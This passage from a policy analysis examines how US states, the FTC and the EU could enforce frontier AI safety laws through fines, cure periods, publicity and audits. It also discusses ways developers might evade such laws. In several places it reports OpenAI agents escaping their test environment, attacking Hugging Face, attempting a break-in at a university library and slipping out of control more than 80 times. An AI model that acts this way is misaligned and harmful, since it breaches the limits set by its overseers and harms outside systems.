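| Date in 2026 | Enforcer | What it did | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Florida | Opened a criminal investigation into ChatGPT's possible role in a shooting | Inquiry; no charges announced |
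| June | Florida | Sued OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT's safety | Allegations |
| August | 15 states | Wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack | Request for information |
| September | California | Opened an investigation and served a subpoena | Inquiry, followed by a suit |
| September | FTC | Confirmed an inquiry into several AI developers | Inquiry; no complaint announced |
| Fall | Florida | Asked a court to halt OpenAI's frontier work unless outsiders oversee it | Request; no ruling reported |
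| Fall | New Mexico | Asked OpenAI for documents about a break-in attempt | Voluntary request |
| November | California | Sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents | Allegations |

In August, 15 states wrote to OpenAI to complain that the company had failed to check whether its test environment was isolated (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). A joint letter requires very few resources from each office and puts several states' questions on record at once, but it can't compel an answer. The Pennsylvania Attorney General, who joined the letter, described the model as one that OpenAI had "released". OpenAI was still testing it, and the company's duties could depend on whether it had released the model.

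New Mexico took a similarly mild approach. Attorney General Raúl Torrez wrote to Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asking for documents about the attempt to break into the University of New Mexico's digital library. He sought "voluntary cooperation" but reserved the right to sue under the state's Unfair Practices Act, according to KANW's *New Mexico attorney general and state lawmaker announce push*.

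A voluntary request can be sensible when an office knows little about an incident. It is quick, and a company that wants to avoid a lawsuit may answer it fully. But the company decides what to leave out, and Torrez's office may not have anyone who would notice the omissions.

California Attorney General Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI but says he got very little. According to his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI supplied public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Bonta accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has worked constructively with his office. If the judge lets the suit proceed, the state's lawyers can use discovery, the court-supervised exchange of evidence, to demand internal documents and question employees under oath.

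OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these were incidents the company reported, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been serious, and others may have involved an agent briefly reaching a website it was supposed to avoid.

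Bonta also alleges that in the weeks before the July attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped the test environment. Hugging Face had to tell the company what had happened. If Bonta can prove his allegation, it would help him show that the attack was foreseeable. But the allegation covers both ignoring the signs and missing them, and a company that misses a warning is less blameworthy than one that sees it and continues anyway.

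The state is asking for up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities in the suit, the total would be $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The total could be much larger if the judge instead counted each person who saw a misleading statement about safety.

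Bonta said in September that his office was examining both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. By early December he had sued only OpenAI. The Hugging Face attack was a good reason to start with OpenAI, but his office has not published what it learned, so the public can't judge whether Anthropic's conduct deserved a suit too.

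Suing OpenAI carried some risk for California. The state attracted $366 billion in AI venture capital in 2026, according to an August report cited in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Half of that was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the money helped turn the state's projected budget deficit into a surplus.

State attorneys general have generally preferred chatbot cases to agent cases. Numerous states have sued over harmful conversations with chatbots, while only a few have sued over agent intrusions or are considering it, according to Legal 500. In May 2026, Pennsylvania asked a court to stop an AI company from presenting its chatbot as a licensed psychiatrist, a case that Mondaq cites as an example of states using existing law. Judges and voters can understand such a case without an expert. Prosecutors with limited staff have good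 reason to prefer these cases, but the cases reveal little about whether a developer can control its most capable models.

These priorities may change after thirteen new attorneys general take office in January 2027. Legal 500 notes that some of them campaigned on AI safety.

### Florida's criminal investigation

Florida has used a wider range of tools against OpenAI than any other state. In April 2026, Attorney General James Uthmeier began a criminal inquiry into ChatGPT's possible part in the previous year's mass shooting at Florida State University, according to ConsumerAffairs (2026). The investigation concerns what the chatbot told a user, not AI agents entering outside systems. To convict a company, prosecutors would ordinarily have to prove every element of a crime beyond a reasonable doubt. Those elements usually include some form of knowledge or intent, which is hard to establish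 when software produced the words.

Uthmeier sued OpenAI in a separate civil case on June 1. The suit alleges product liability, negligence and deceptive business practices, and seeks penalties and limits on collecting data from children under 13, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names Altman as a defendant alongside five OpenAI entities. The FTC declined to name Zuckerberg as a defendant in 2019, and Bonta's suit has so far named no executive. Suing executives personally may make them more attentive to safety, but it also brings publicity to the official who sues.

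By early October Uthmeier had also asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. Congress has debated this kind of supervision for the whole industry, and he was effectively asking a Florida judge to create it for one company.

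### The federal response

The federal government has been slower to act in public. An FTC official confirmed on September 30 that the agency was conducting an industry-wide inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The attack therefore probably did not prompt the inquiry, though the agency could have expanded it afterward.

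The FTC had announced no complaint, settlement or order from this inquiry by early December. Without a frontier AI statute, it would have to show that a developer had deceived people or treated them unfairly. As with Facebook in 2012, a first violation would usually bring an order rather than a fine. The order could be useful if it required the developer to isolate test environments properly and the FTC checked the work itself, instead of relying on an assessor hired by the company, as it had under the Facebook order.

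In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also interacted in unexpected ways with websites run by the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, CBS News reported. By early December, no federal agency had publicly announced charges or a lawsuit over those incidents.

### What happens when inspectors lose their discretion

The FTC's delay with Facebook and Texas's long inactivity make discretion look like a weakness. A legislature could respond by requiring enforcers to inspect every company on a schedule. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) tested a version of this with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India.

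The researchers randomly chose about half of 960 industrial plants for extra inspections over two years, which brought those plants up to the required minimum number of inspections. The regulator continued to visit the other plants at its own discretion, usually when it had reason to suspect a problem.

The plants chosen for extra inspections were more than twice as likely to be inspected and cited for exceeding pollution limits. But the regulator was no more likely to catch the worst polluters, those emitting at least five times the legal limit, or to impose costly penalties. Average emissions did not fall significantly.

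Duflo and colleagues then used records of about 10,000 interactions between plants and the regulator to estimate what inspections cost the plants. On average, an extra inspection cost a plant about half as much as an ordinary one. The regulator already had a good idea which plants were dangerous and reserved its severe penalties for them, so random visits mostly found smaller violations.

This is strong evidence that discretion can help a regulator with too few inspectors. It applies less well to AI, because Gujarat's regulator had to choose among hundreds of plants, while California could examine every large frontier developer. An AI enforcer may also know too little to choose well. Bonta's office had to ask OpenAI how often its agents had escaped, whereas Gujarat's inspectors could measure chimney emissions themselves.

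In *Understanding Disparities in Punishment*, Kang and Silveira (2021) studied how California's water regulators use their discretion over penalties. The regulators often punish wastewater plants differently for similar violations. This could be favoritism, or the regulators may know that one plant can fix its problem cheaply while another would need years and a new building. A large fine might get the first plant to comply but only take money from the second.

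Nobody can directly observe a plant's true compliance costs, so Kang and Silveira estimated them with a statistical model. They used records of violations and penalties from before and after the state stepped up enforcement in the late 2000s to infer how plants responded and how much the regulators cared about reducing violations. They then simulated a system in which regulators had to treat plants alike. Compared with that system, letting regulators use what they knew about each plant produced better results on balance.

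This evidence is weaker than evidence from a field experiment because the conclusion depends on the model's assumptions about how regulators and plants behave. Many of the plants also belonged to local governments, which may respond to fines differently from a company competing to release a better AI model.

Since 2000, California's water law has limited regulators' discretion by setting a mandatory minimum penalty of $3,000 for each serious violation of a discharge limit. Regulators can still seek much more when a case deserves it. An AI safety law could similarly set an automatic daily penalty for late incident reports and let the enforcer decide when a developer's failure to contain its models justifies a lawsuit.

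## Whether penalties deter large AI developers

Automatic penalties would make a fine more certain, but the fine also has to be large enough to change what a company does. Economists usually judge this with a model from Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), in which people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than they expect to lose.

### Becker's model

For a company that weighs only money, the rule is short. The company complies when

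p × F > G

where G is what the company gains by breaking the rule, F is the penalty it would pay, and p is its chance of having to pay. The product p × F is the expected penalty.

A developer considering filing an incident report late might estimate a 50 percent chance that the state notices, a 40 percent chance that the attorney general then sues, and a 50 percent chance that the state wins. The overall chance of a penalty, p, is the product of these, or 10 percent. If the penalty is $1 million, the expected penalty is $100,000, so the developer will file on time only if the delay is worth less than that. Enforcement capacity and discretion both affect p, because an office without an engineer is less likely to notice the violation and an office that prefers chatbot cases is less likely to sue.

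Becker concluded that governments could deter violations with far fewer investigators by raising fines, since a 1 percent chance of a $10 million fine deters as well as a 10 percent chance of a $1 million fine. A cap on penalties prevents governments from making up for fewer investigators with larger fines. California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation, so even if the state caught and fined every violator, the penalty alone would not deter a violation worth $2 million to the developer.

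The calculation assumes that the company knows p, F and G reasonably well, treats a small chance of a large loss the same as a guaranteed small loss of equal expected value, and cares as much about a fine three years from now as about revenue today. It also assumes that the company acts as one person, so that whoever decides to break the rule also bears the penalty, and that the fine is the only bad consequence. None of these assumptions fully holds for AI developers, but the model is still useful for finding penalties that are plainly too small.

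### Ten minutes of revenue

OpenAI ended November 2026 with annualized revenue of $50 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million about every ten and a half minutes. Some reports in the fall used $70 billion, or $1 million about every seven and a half minutes, but Infobae's *OpenAI esperaba llegar a 70.000 millones de dólares* (2026) describes that figure as the company's projection for the end of the year.

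| Maximum penalty | Amount | Time OpenAI needs to take in that much |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 10.5 minutes |
| New York or Illinois, one repeat violation | $3 million | 32 minutes |
| FRONTIER Act, a violation lasting 90 days | $90 million | 16 hours |
| FRONTIER Act, breach of an emergency order for one day | $10 million | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| FRONTIER Act, breach of an emergency order for 90 days | $900 million | 6.6 days |
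| EU AI Act, 3 percent of annual turnover | $1.5 billion | 11 days |

The EU figure comes from Article 101 of the AI Act, which lets the European Commission fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent is about 11 days of revenue for a company of any size, so unlike the American caps, the EU ceiling rises as a company grows.

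The cap is based on the previous year's revenue, though, so it lags behind a fast-growing company. OpenAI expects revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). That implies about $35 billion for 2026, so the largest fine the Commission could impose in 2027 would be about $1.05 billion, less than four days of that year's expected revenue. Regulators also tend to impose fines well below the maximum. Ireland's €1.2 billion fine against Meta in 2023 was about 1 percent of the company's revenue the year before, while the privacy law it was imposed under allows 4 percent.

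A $1 million penalty would be negligible for OpenAI or Anthropic, although revenue exaggerates how easily OpenAI can pay. Annualized revenue is a projection from current subscriptions and recent usage. OpenAI actually took in $10 billion in the third quarter and had an operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). The same article reports that the company had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September. Anthropic took in about $17 billion in the third quarter, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), and had $131 billion on hand, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

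A penalty that a company can easily afford may still deter it, because under Becker's rule deterrence depends on how the penalty compares with the gain from the violation. California's incident reports are short and confidential, so filing on time might take only a few days of work by lawyers and engineers. If a company saves only that work by filing late, an expected penalty of $100,000 could be enough to deter it.

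A company gains much more from withholding a report if it fears that the report will leak or start an investigation. OpenAI was raising money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. If news of a serious failure would have lowered that valuation by 0.1%, keeping quiet would have been worth $1.25 billion to the company's owners, far more than any penalty in the state statutes.

A developer can also gain by releasing a model early. Suppose its safety framework requires two more weeks of testing on a model that will add 5 percent to annual revenue of $50 billion. Skipping the tests brings in about $96 million. If computing and other costs absorb half of that, the gain, G, is $48 million. With a 50 percent chance of being penalized, the company complies only if the penalty exceeds $96 million, which is 96 times the most that SB 53 allows for one violation. The 5 percent is hypothetical,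 and developers cannot predict well how much a model will add to revenue. GPT-6 sharply increased OpenAI's sales after its September launch, according to Infobae, while GPT-6.2 had little effect.

By the same arithmetic, fines may not be enough to enforce the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders. OpenAI takes in about $137 million on an average day. If the Secretary of Commerce suspended a model that brought in more than $10 million a day after costs, a company that cared only about fines would keep running it and pay them. The sponsors evidently expected this, because the bill also allows prison sentences for willful violations.

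### One violation or thousands

All these totals depend on how a court counts violations. The hypothetical developer that discovered an incident on March 1 and reported it on April 10 was 25 days late under California's 15-day rule and 37 days late under the 72-hour rules elsewhere. The table shows its maximum penalty for a first offense under each law.

| Law | Counting the late report once | Counting each day | What the text supports |
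|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | $25 million | Once; no daily clause |
| New York and Illinois | $1 million | $109 million | Once; daily penalties only for registration failures |
| FRONTIER Act | $1 million | $37 million | Each day, expressly |

The $109 million is $1 million for the first day and $3 million for each of the next 36. A court would probably reject this daily calculation. The RAISE Act, in the New York State Legislature's text, sets a penalty of $1,000 "for each day" that a developer fails to file its registration statement, but the clause on incident reports doesn't include those words. Judges usually infer from such a contrast that legislators left the words out on purpose. Illinois has the same contrast, according to the National Law Review summary. New York's proposed RAISE Act 2.0 would reportedly introduce fines of $3 million a day.

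New York's text is less clear about what counts as a "subsequent" violation. A developer that files three late reports before anyone sues could face a maximum penalty of $7 million if every violation after the first is subsequent, or $3 million if the higher penalty applies only after a court has found an earlier violation. The second reading would fit a law meant to punish companies that ignore a warning, but the statute does not mention an earlier judgment.

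A developer can also breach several duties in one incident. If it reports late, it may also have ignored the response plan in its safety framework and then told the public that it followed the framework. SB 53 and the New York statute list these as separate grounds for a penalty, so a state could plausibly claim three violations. A court might object if the state were describing the same lapse in three ways.

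None of the frontier statutes supports counting each affected user as a separate violation, because the developer owes its report to the government. By contrast, in People v. Superior Court (1973), a consumer protection case about door-to-door encyclopedia sales, the California Supreme Court counted violations by the number of people who heard the false claims. In another consumer protection case, a California judge in 2020 counted about 275,000 violations in Johnson & Johnson's marketing of pelvic mesh implants and imposed $1,250 for each, a total of $344 million. An appeals court later reduced the penalty to $302 million.

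California's maximum is $2,500 per violation, so if a court counted each reader as a violation, a misleading statement about safety would need to reach only 400 Californians to match the SB 53 cap. ChatGPT has roughly 1.2 billion weekly users, based on figures PYMNTS reports. If a million Californians had read the statement, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. A judge would almost certainly award much less, since the state and federal constitutions forbid excessive fines. But the threat of such a penalty gives the attorney general a much better bargaining position than SB 53 does, if the company made a false public statement. A late report doesn't mislead customers unless the company had promised them it would report on time.

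A daily penalty also gives a developer that has missed a reporting deadline a reason to report sooner. Under SB 53, the maximum penalty is the same whether the developer reports on day 16 or day 300, although a judge can consider the delay when deciding how severe the violation was.

Large penalties can discourage a company from reporting an incident after it has missed the deadline. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that finds an unreported incident 200 days after the deadline would expose itself to $200 million in penalties by admitting it. If it thinks nobody else will find out, it has a strong incentive to stay silent. Congress could reduce this problem by sharply discounting the penalty for developers that come forward on their own.

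### Texas gives companies 60 days

Some laws let a company avoid a penalty by correcting the violation within a set time, called a cure period. The clearest example in AI is the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026. It prohibits developing or deploying AI for certain harmful purposes, such as intentionally encouraging suicide or unlawfully discriminating. Only the state attorney general can enforce it.

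Before suing, the Texas attorney general must send the company a written notice and wait 60 days. The company avoids the suit if, in that time, it fixes the violation, documents how it did so, changes its internal policies to prevent a repeat, and confirms all this in writing. Otherwise, a court can impose penalties of $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation the company could have fixed, $80,000 to $200,000 for each one it could not, and $2,000 to $40,000 for each day a violation continues. A false promise to the attorney general carries a penalty of $10,000 to $12,000.

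In Becker's model, a cure period can reduce the penalty, F, to zero the first time a company is caught. A company that cares only about money would then break the rule, keep the proceeds, and stop when it received notice of the violation. It would pay only to fix the problem, an expense it would also have had if it had complied from the start.

Cure periods work better on companies that broke the rule by mistake, since they want to comply and only need to learn what they did wrong. The office can also get many small violations corrected by sending letters. When California's privacy law had a 30-day cure period, most of the companies the state notified corrected their violations in time.

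A 60-day cure period works poorly for late incident reports, because filing the missing report after a notice does not restore the early warning that the deadline was meant to give the state. The three frontier statutes have no cure period before a penalty suit, and a 60-day period would be four times as long as California's reporting deadline.

The FRONTIER Act is more sensible about when to give developers a chance to fix a problem before enforcement. The Secretary must normally let a developer remove a danger before ordering it to suspend a model, because the purpose of the order is to remove the danger. A developer that files a report late gets no similar chance to avoid a penalty.

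### Costs beyond the fine

A company that expects only a fine can treat it as a price, but an injunction can take away what the company hoped to gain. If a judge forbids a release until testing is finished, the company cannot pay $1 million and release the model anyway. The FRONTIER Act would make injunctions easier to get in emergencies. If the Justice Department showed that a developer had breached an order or was about to, the court would have to issue an injunction, and the government would not have to prove irreparable harm, which it ordinarily must.

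Court orders and settlements also raise the cost of the next violation. In October 2026, a medical practice and its technology supplier paid New York and Connecticut about $2.7 million over a data breach and agreed to pay another $1.3 million if either broke the terms, according to Crowell & Moring. Facebook paid nothing in its first settlement with the FTC, then paid $5 billion after the agency accused it of breaking that settlement.

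A settlement's conduct terms can matter more than the money. Frontier Communications paid Connecticut $625,000 over a breach that exposed the data of 58,841 residents, or less than $11 per resident. It also had to build a security program that reports to the chief executive and get an outside assessment within a year, according to Crowell & Moring. Under similar terms, an AI developer might spend much more than $1 million isolating its test environments to an outside assessor's satisfaction.

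Litigation is expensive for developers even before any penalty. Engineers have to preserve records and testify, and documents disclosed in the case can help other plaintiffs. Innocent companies bear this burden too, so it deters violations only if the enforcement office chooses its targets well. A wealthy developer can also use the expense of litigation to put pressure on a small state office.

Customers and investors may react more strongly to a safety violation than a court would. Infobae reported that shares in SoftBank, which has a large stake in OpenAI, fell 7 percent in Tokyo after news that OpenAI's revenue had stalled. That was commercial news, so the drop doesn't show how investors would react to a violation. Still, a developer preparing to sell shares to the public has good reason to avoid a finding that it misled the government.

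A company found to have broken the law can also lose government contracts, because federal agencies can bar businesses from government work for serious misconduct. In 2025, the Defense Department awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million. But an agency that depends on a developer's models may be unwilling to bar it, which makes the threat less credible for the largest developers than for their smaller rivals.

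Becker's model, applied to a company, also treats the company as one decision maker. But an executive who earns a bonus for an early launch may leave before the state sues, and the shareholders pay the fine. The state statutes direct their penalties at developers, so they do not address this difference in incentives. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, anyone who willfully breached an emergency order, or directed someone else to do so, could face up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. This is the only penalty in the bill that an executive could not leave to the shareholders. It would not apply to late reports or violations of safety frameworks.

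### Fines at paper mills

Real companies don't follow Becker's rule exactly, so it helps to look at what they do after regulators act. Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward studied about 200 large American pulp and paper mills in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005), mostly using records from the 1990s. Mills had to report their water pollution every month, so the researchers could see violations whether or not an inspector came. They compared violation rates after a state fined a mill with rates at other times and in other states.

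One additional fine reduced the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds over the following year. Almost all of the effect came through the regulator's reputation. Managers at other mills saw that the state was willing to impose fines and raised their estimate of the chance of being fined. Warnings and other non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect.

States did not fine mills at random times, so some fines probably followed unusually bad periods, after which violations might have fallen anyway. The researchers controlled for many differences among plants and over time, but a study like this cannot fully rule that out.

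The finding is encouraging for SB 53 because modest fines changed behavior at companies that were not fined. The attorney general has brought no SB 53 penalty case, so a first one would show every developer that the office is willing to enforce the law. There are so few developers that all of their lawyers would read the complaint. The finding also suggests that letters from attorneys general will achieve little if no penalty ever follows, although those letters attract far more publicity than a warning to a paper mill.

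But a mill could usually meet a known limit by running its treatment equipment properly, whereas an AI developer might have to delay a valuable model to comply. A fine on a rival would not reduce the cost of that delay. The result therefore applies best to reporting deadlines and other duties that cost little to meet.

### Penalties that grow with each violation

*Escalation of Scrutiny* (2020), by Wesley Blundell, Gautam Gowrisankaran and Ashley Langer, examines how the Environmental Protection Agency and the states enforce the Clean Air Act. A plant with serious or repeated violations can become a "high priority violator", which brings more inspections and larger fines until it fixes the problem. This gives plants a reason to invest in pollution controls, either to avoid that status or to leave it quickly.

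The researchers used data from seven polluting industries between 2007 and 2013 to estimate what investment, fines and high priority status cost each plant. They then simulated a system in which regulators ignored each plant's compliance record. Pollution damage was 164 percent higher under that system, with total fines unchanged.

This result comes from a simulation, so it depends on whether the model describes plants' decisions correctly. But it is plausible that most plants respond to the threat of harsher treatment, which lets regulators save their heaviest penalties for the few that don't.

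New York and Illinois do this to a small degree by setting a higher penalty for later violations. A developer that would ignore a $1 million penalty will probably ignore $3 million as well. In the air pollution program, a bad record also brought closer scrutiny. The two states could do the same by requiring more frequent audits after a developer's first violation. The developer would then have to give auditors time and access as well as spend money.

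Escalating penalties also work only when regulators can detect repeated violations and the early ones do limited harm. The Clean Air Act program covered thousands of plants, many of which moved between categories. Each AI developer may have only a few proven violations in a decade, and the first could be catastrophic. Escalating penalties therefore make more sense for late reports and incomplete documents than for the dangerous conduct those documents describe.

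### Bad publicity

Matthew Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) isolates the effect of publicity. In 2009 OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, began issuing press releases about employers whose penalties exceeded a cutoff, generally $40,000 or $45,000 depending on the region. Employers just above and just below the cutoff had usually behaved much alike, but only those above it were likely to get a press release. Johnson compared what happened afterward at other workplaces near each group.

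Later inspections found 73 percent fewer violations at workplaces in the same industry within five kilometers of an employer just above the cutoff. Workers there also had fewer injuries. Johnson estimated that OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

This design is the most convincing of the three because the cutoff separated similar employers almost by chance. But employers on both sides of the cutoff had been penalized, so it measures only what publicity adds to a fine.

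AI developers may respond less, because their failures are already national news. A press release about a $1 million penalty would add little to months of coverage of the Hugging Face attack. It could matter much more if the violation were a late incident report, which the public would otherwise never hear about. A company would also find it harder to dismiss an official finding than an accusation from a watchdog group.

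Johnson's evidence suggested that employers worried about how their workers would react, and that the effect was stronger where unions had more influence. Frontier developers have few unionized engineers, but they compete intensely for researchers, some of whom chose their employer because of its safety promises. A researcher who learned that the company had hidden an incident could leave for a rival within weeks, and replacing their skills would cost far more than $1 million. Under SB 53, that pressure works only after someone makes the violation public, which the attorney general could do by announcing even a small penalty.

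## How developers can avoid the rules, and what detects it

Fines and press releases deter a violation only if developers expect that it could be discovered. A developer can escape a frontier AI statute by lawfully avoiding its requirements, concealing violations or complying only on paper, and each calls for a different response.

Lawful avoidance means arranging a business so that a rule doesn't apply to it, for example by keeping a training run just below the computing threshold. Enforcers cannot punish it, so only a legislature or an agency with rulemaking power can stop it. Concealment means breaking a rule and hiding the evidence, for example by discovering a serious incident and never reporting it. Paper compliance means producing the required documents while doing little to achieve their purpose. A developer breaks the law if it publishes a detailed safety framework and ignores it,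 but probably not if the framework is too vague to violate.

A company can comply only on paper without intending to. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of how companies try to make AI fair, safe and accountable. Companies had adopted more guidelines, documentation and software tools, but their staff often lacked the training and support to do this work well. The review urges regulators to favor substantive accountability over procedural compliance. The studies covered the industry generally, and about two-thirds relied on interviews, so they can't show how often a frontier developer's safety documents misdescribe its work.

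### Weak points in the frontier statutes

Under SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, the computing that counts toward the 10^26 threshold includes fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts an existing model to a new purpose. Curl (2025) points out in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* that this rule is hard to apply when a company fine-tunes someone else's model. Alibaba, for example, did not disclose how much computing it used to train Qwen, whose weights it publishes, so a company building on Qwen might not know whether its version had crossed the threshold, and neither would the state. Airbnb uses Qwen extensively and could, in theory, become a frontier developer by fine-tuning it for customer service. But if the state counted only the fine-tuning and ignored the original training, companies could offer models close to the frontier with very little oversight.

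Distillation, which means training a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", creates a larger gap because the student can come close to the teacher's abilities with far less computing. Curl warns that a developer could bypass SB 53 by training a large teacher and distilling it into a student below the threshold. The student, which the public would use, would fall outside the law, but the warning is slightly overstated because the developer would still have duties concerning the teacher, including its internal use. A company that distilled another developer's model without ever training a large one would escape the law entirely.

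The FRONTIER Act's sponsors evidently anticipated that developers might avoid the rules by training new models on the outputs of existing ones. In the U.S. House of Representatives text, an emergency order against a model also covers later models trained substantially on its outputs, unless the order exempts them. The bill's definition of a frontier model has no similar provision. California's Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

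Revenue is easier to check, because companies already keep audited accounts. SB 53 and the federal bill both count affiliates, so a developer cannot easily avoid the rules by moving its training into a subsidiary. But the federal bill defines affiliates as companies linked by control "through an intermediary", which, read literally, excludes a subsidiary that its parent owns directly. A judge would probably reject that reading, and Congress could rule it out by adding the words "directly or". The state thresholds use the previous calendar year's revenue, so a developer that first passed $500 million in February 2027 would not count as large until January 2028.

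A developer must publish a new report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. SB 53 requires each large developer to explain in its own framework how it decides when a change is substantial, so a developer could choose a lenient test and update its model in small steps without publishing a new report. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would write the test, but the bill's definition covers only changes in how a developer deploys a model, such as adding a feature or releasing its weights. Further training that made a model much better at hacking might not require a report unless the result counted as a "new" model.

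Developers can avoid the rules most easily by writing vague frameworks. A developer that promises only safeguards appropriate to the risk can hardly break its promise. If it instead promised not to release any model that passes more than 20 percent of its hacking tests until outsiders had approved the safeguards, its test records would show a violation. Developers can also loosen a framework later. Illinois will require them to disclose a material change within 30 days and justify it, according to the National Law Review, but they won't need anyone's approval.

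Developers can redact parts of what they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, and they initially decide what qualifies. California requires them to keep the redacted text for five years, while the federal bill would require them to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. If the US Attorney General or a participating state thought a developer had redacted too much of a verification organization's assessment, the Under Secretary would have 30 days to review the redaction.

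| Weak point | Who could notice | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Computing just below the threshold | State attorney general, from an employee or training records | Subpoena the records; no penalty if the total is truly below the line |
| Distilled models | Outside researchers, from the model's abilities | Ask a legislature to widen the definition |
| Revenue and affiliates | State attorneys general; the agencies that register developers in New York and Illinois | Subpoena accounts; seek $1,000 a day for failure to register |
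| "Substantial modification" | Customers who see a new feature | Complain to the state attorney general, who can sue over a missing report |
| Loosely drafted frameworks | Anyone who reads them | New York's office could tighten requirements by regulation, as could the federal Under Secretary; California's attorney general cannot order a rewrite |
| Excessive redactions | State attorney general; federal Under Secretary under the bill | Subpoena the original; review it directly under the bill |

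The amount of computing used in training is the hardest of these for outsiders to check. A 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above the same threshold, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

### New York City's law on hiring software

The best evidence on how companies respond to such rules comes from the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021). Since July 2023, employers that use certain software to screen applicants for jobs or promotions have had to have an independent auditor check it for racial and sex bias every year. They must post a summary of the results and tell applicants about the software. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, with penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

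The audits compare how often the software selects people from different groups. If it advances 50 percent of white applicants and 35 percent of Black applicants, the ratio of the two rates is 0.7. Federal guidance has long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum.

The law covers software only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgment. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each described its hiring process. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) describes employers' freedom to decide whether the law covers them as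 "unfettered".

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators posed as job seekers and searched for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5 percent) and notices to applicants from 13 (3 percent). Gerchick and colleagues (2025) still found only 44 audit reports publicly available by early November 2024.

The researchers could not tell whether any single missing audit broke the law, so these figures do not prove mass disobedience. An employer might not use such software, might have decided that its software fell outside the definition, might still be looking for an auditor, or might have completed an audit and chosen not to post it. Outsiders can therefore count only the employers that comply, a problem the study calls "null compliance."

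Nearly all the posted audits showed ratios above 0.8. The software may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have withheld them. They had a financial reason to, since one violation that lasted a whole year would cost at most $547,500, while publishing a poor ratio could lead to a much more expensive discrimination suit. Even a posted audit might reveal little, because the city left auditors to decide what access they needed, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024).

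In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reviewed New York City's first two years of enforcing its AI hiring law and called the enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75 percent of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 helpline never reached the department that enforces the law. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one test caller was told to complain to the employer.

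The department had also reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. The department didn't use its enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office when deciding whether companies had broken the law, though both were available.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It fully accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints, create a process for finding violations without them, or investigate all the potential violations the auditors identified.

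Accounts differ on whether the department could have done more. *Null Compliance* reports that the law gives it no power to investigate proactively, while Timko and Schmidt, whose firm advises employers on bias audits, report that the law allows proactive enforcement. The comptroller's staff found their 17 potential violations in audits that companies had already posted, and the department probably needed no special power to read those.

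Frontier developers have less freedom to decide that the law doesn't cover them, because the largest ones are far above the thresholds. But they still decide whether an event was a critical safety incident. If California's emergency office received no reports for a year, there might have been no incidents, the developers might have read the definition narrowly, or one of them might have hidden an incident. A legislature could reduce this uncertainty by requiring developers to log the events they chose not to report, with their reasons, and letting an auditor or the state attorney general sample the log.

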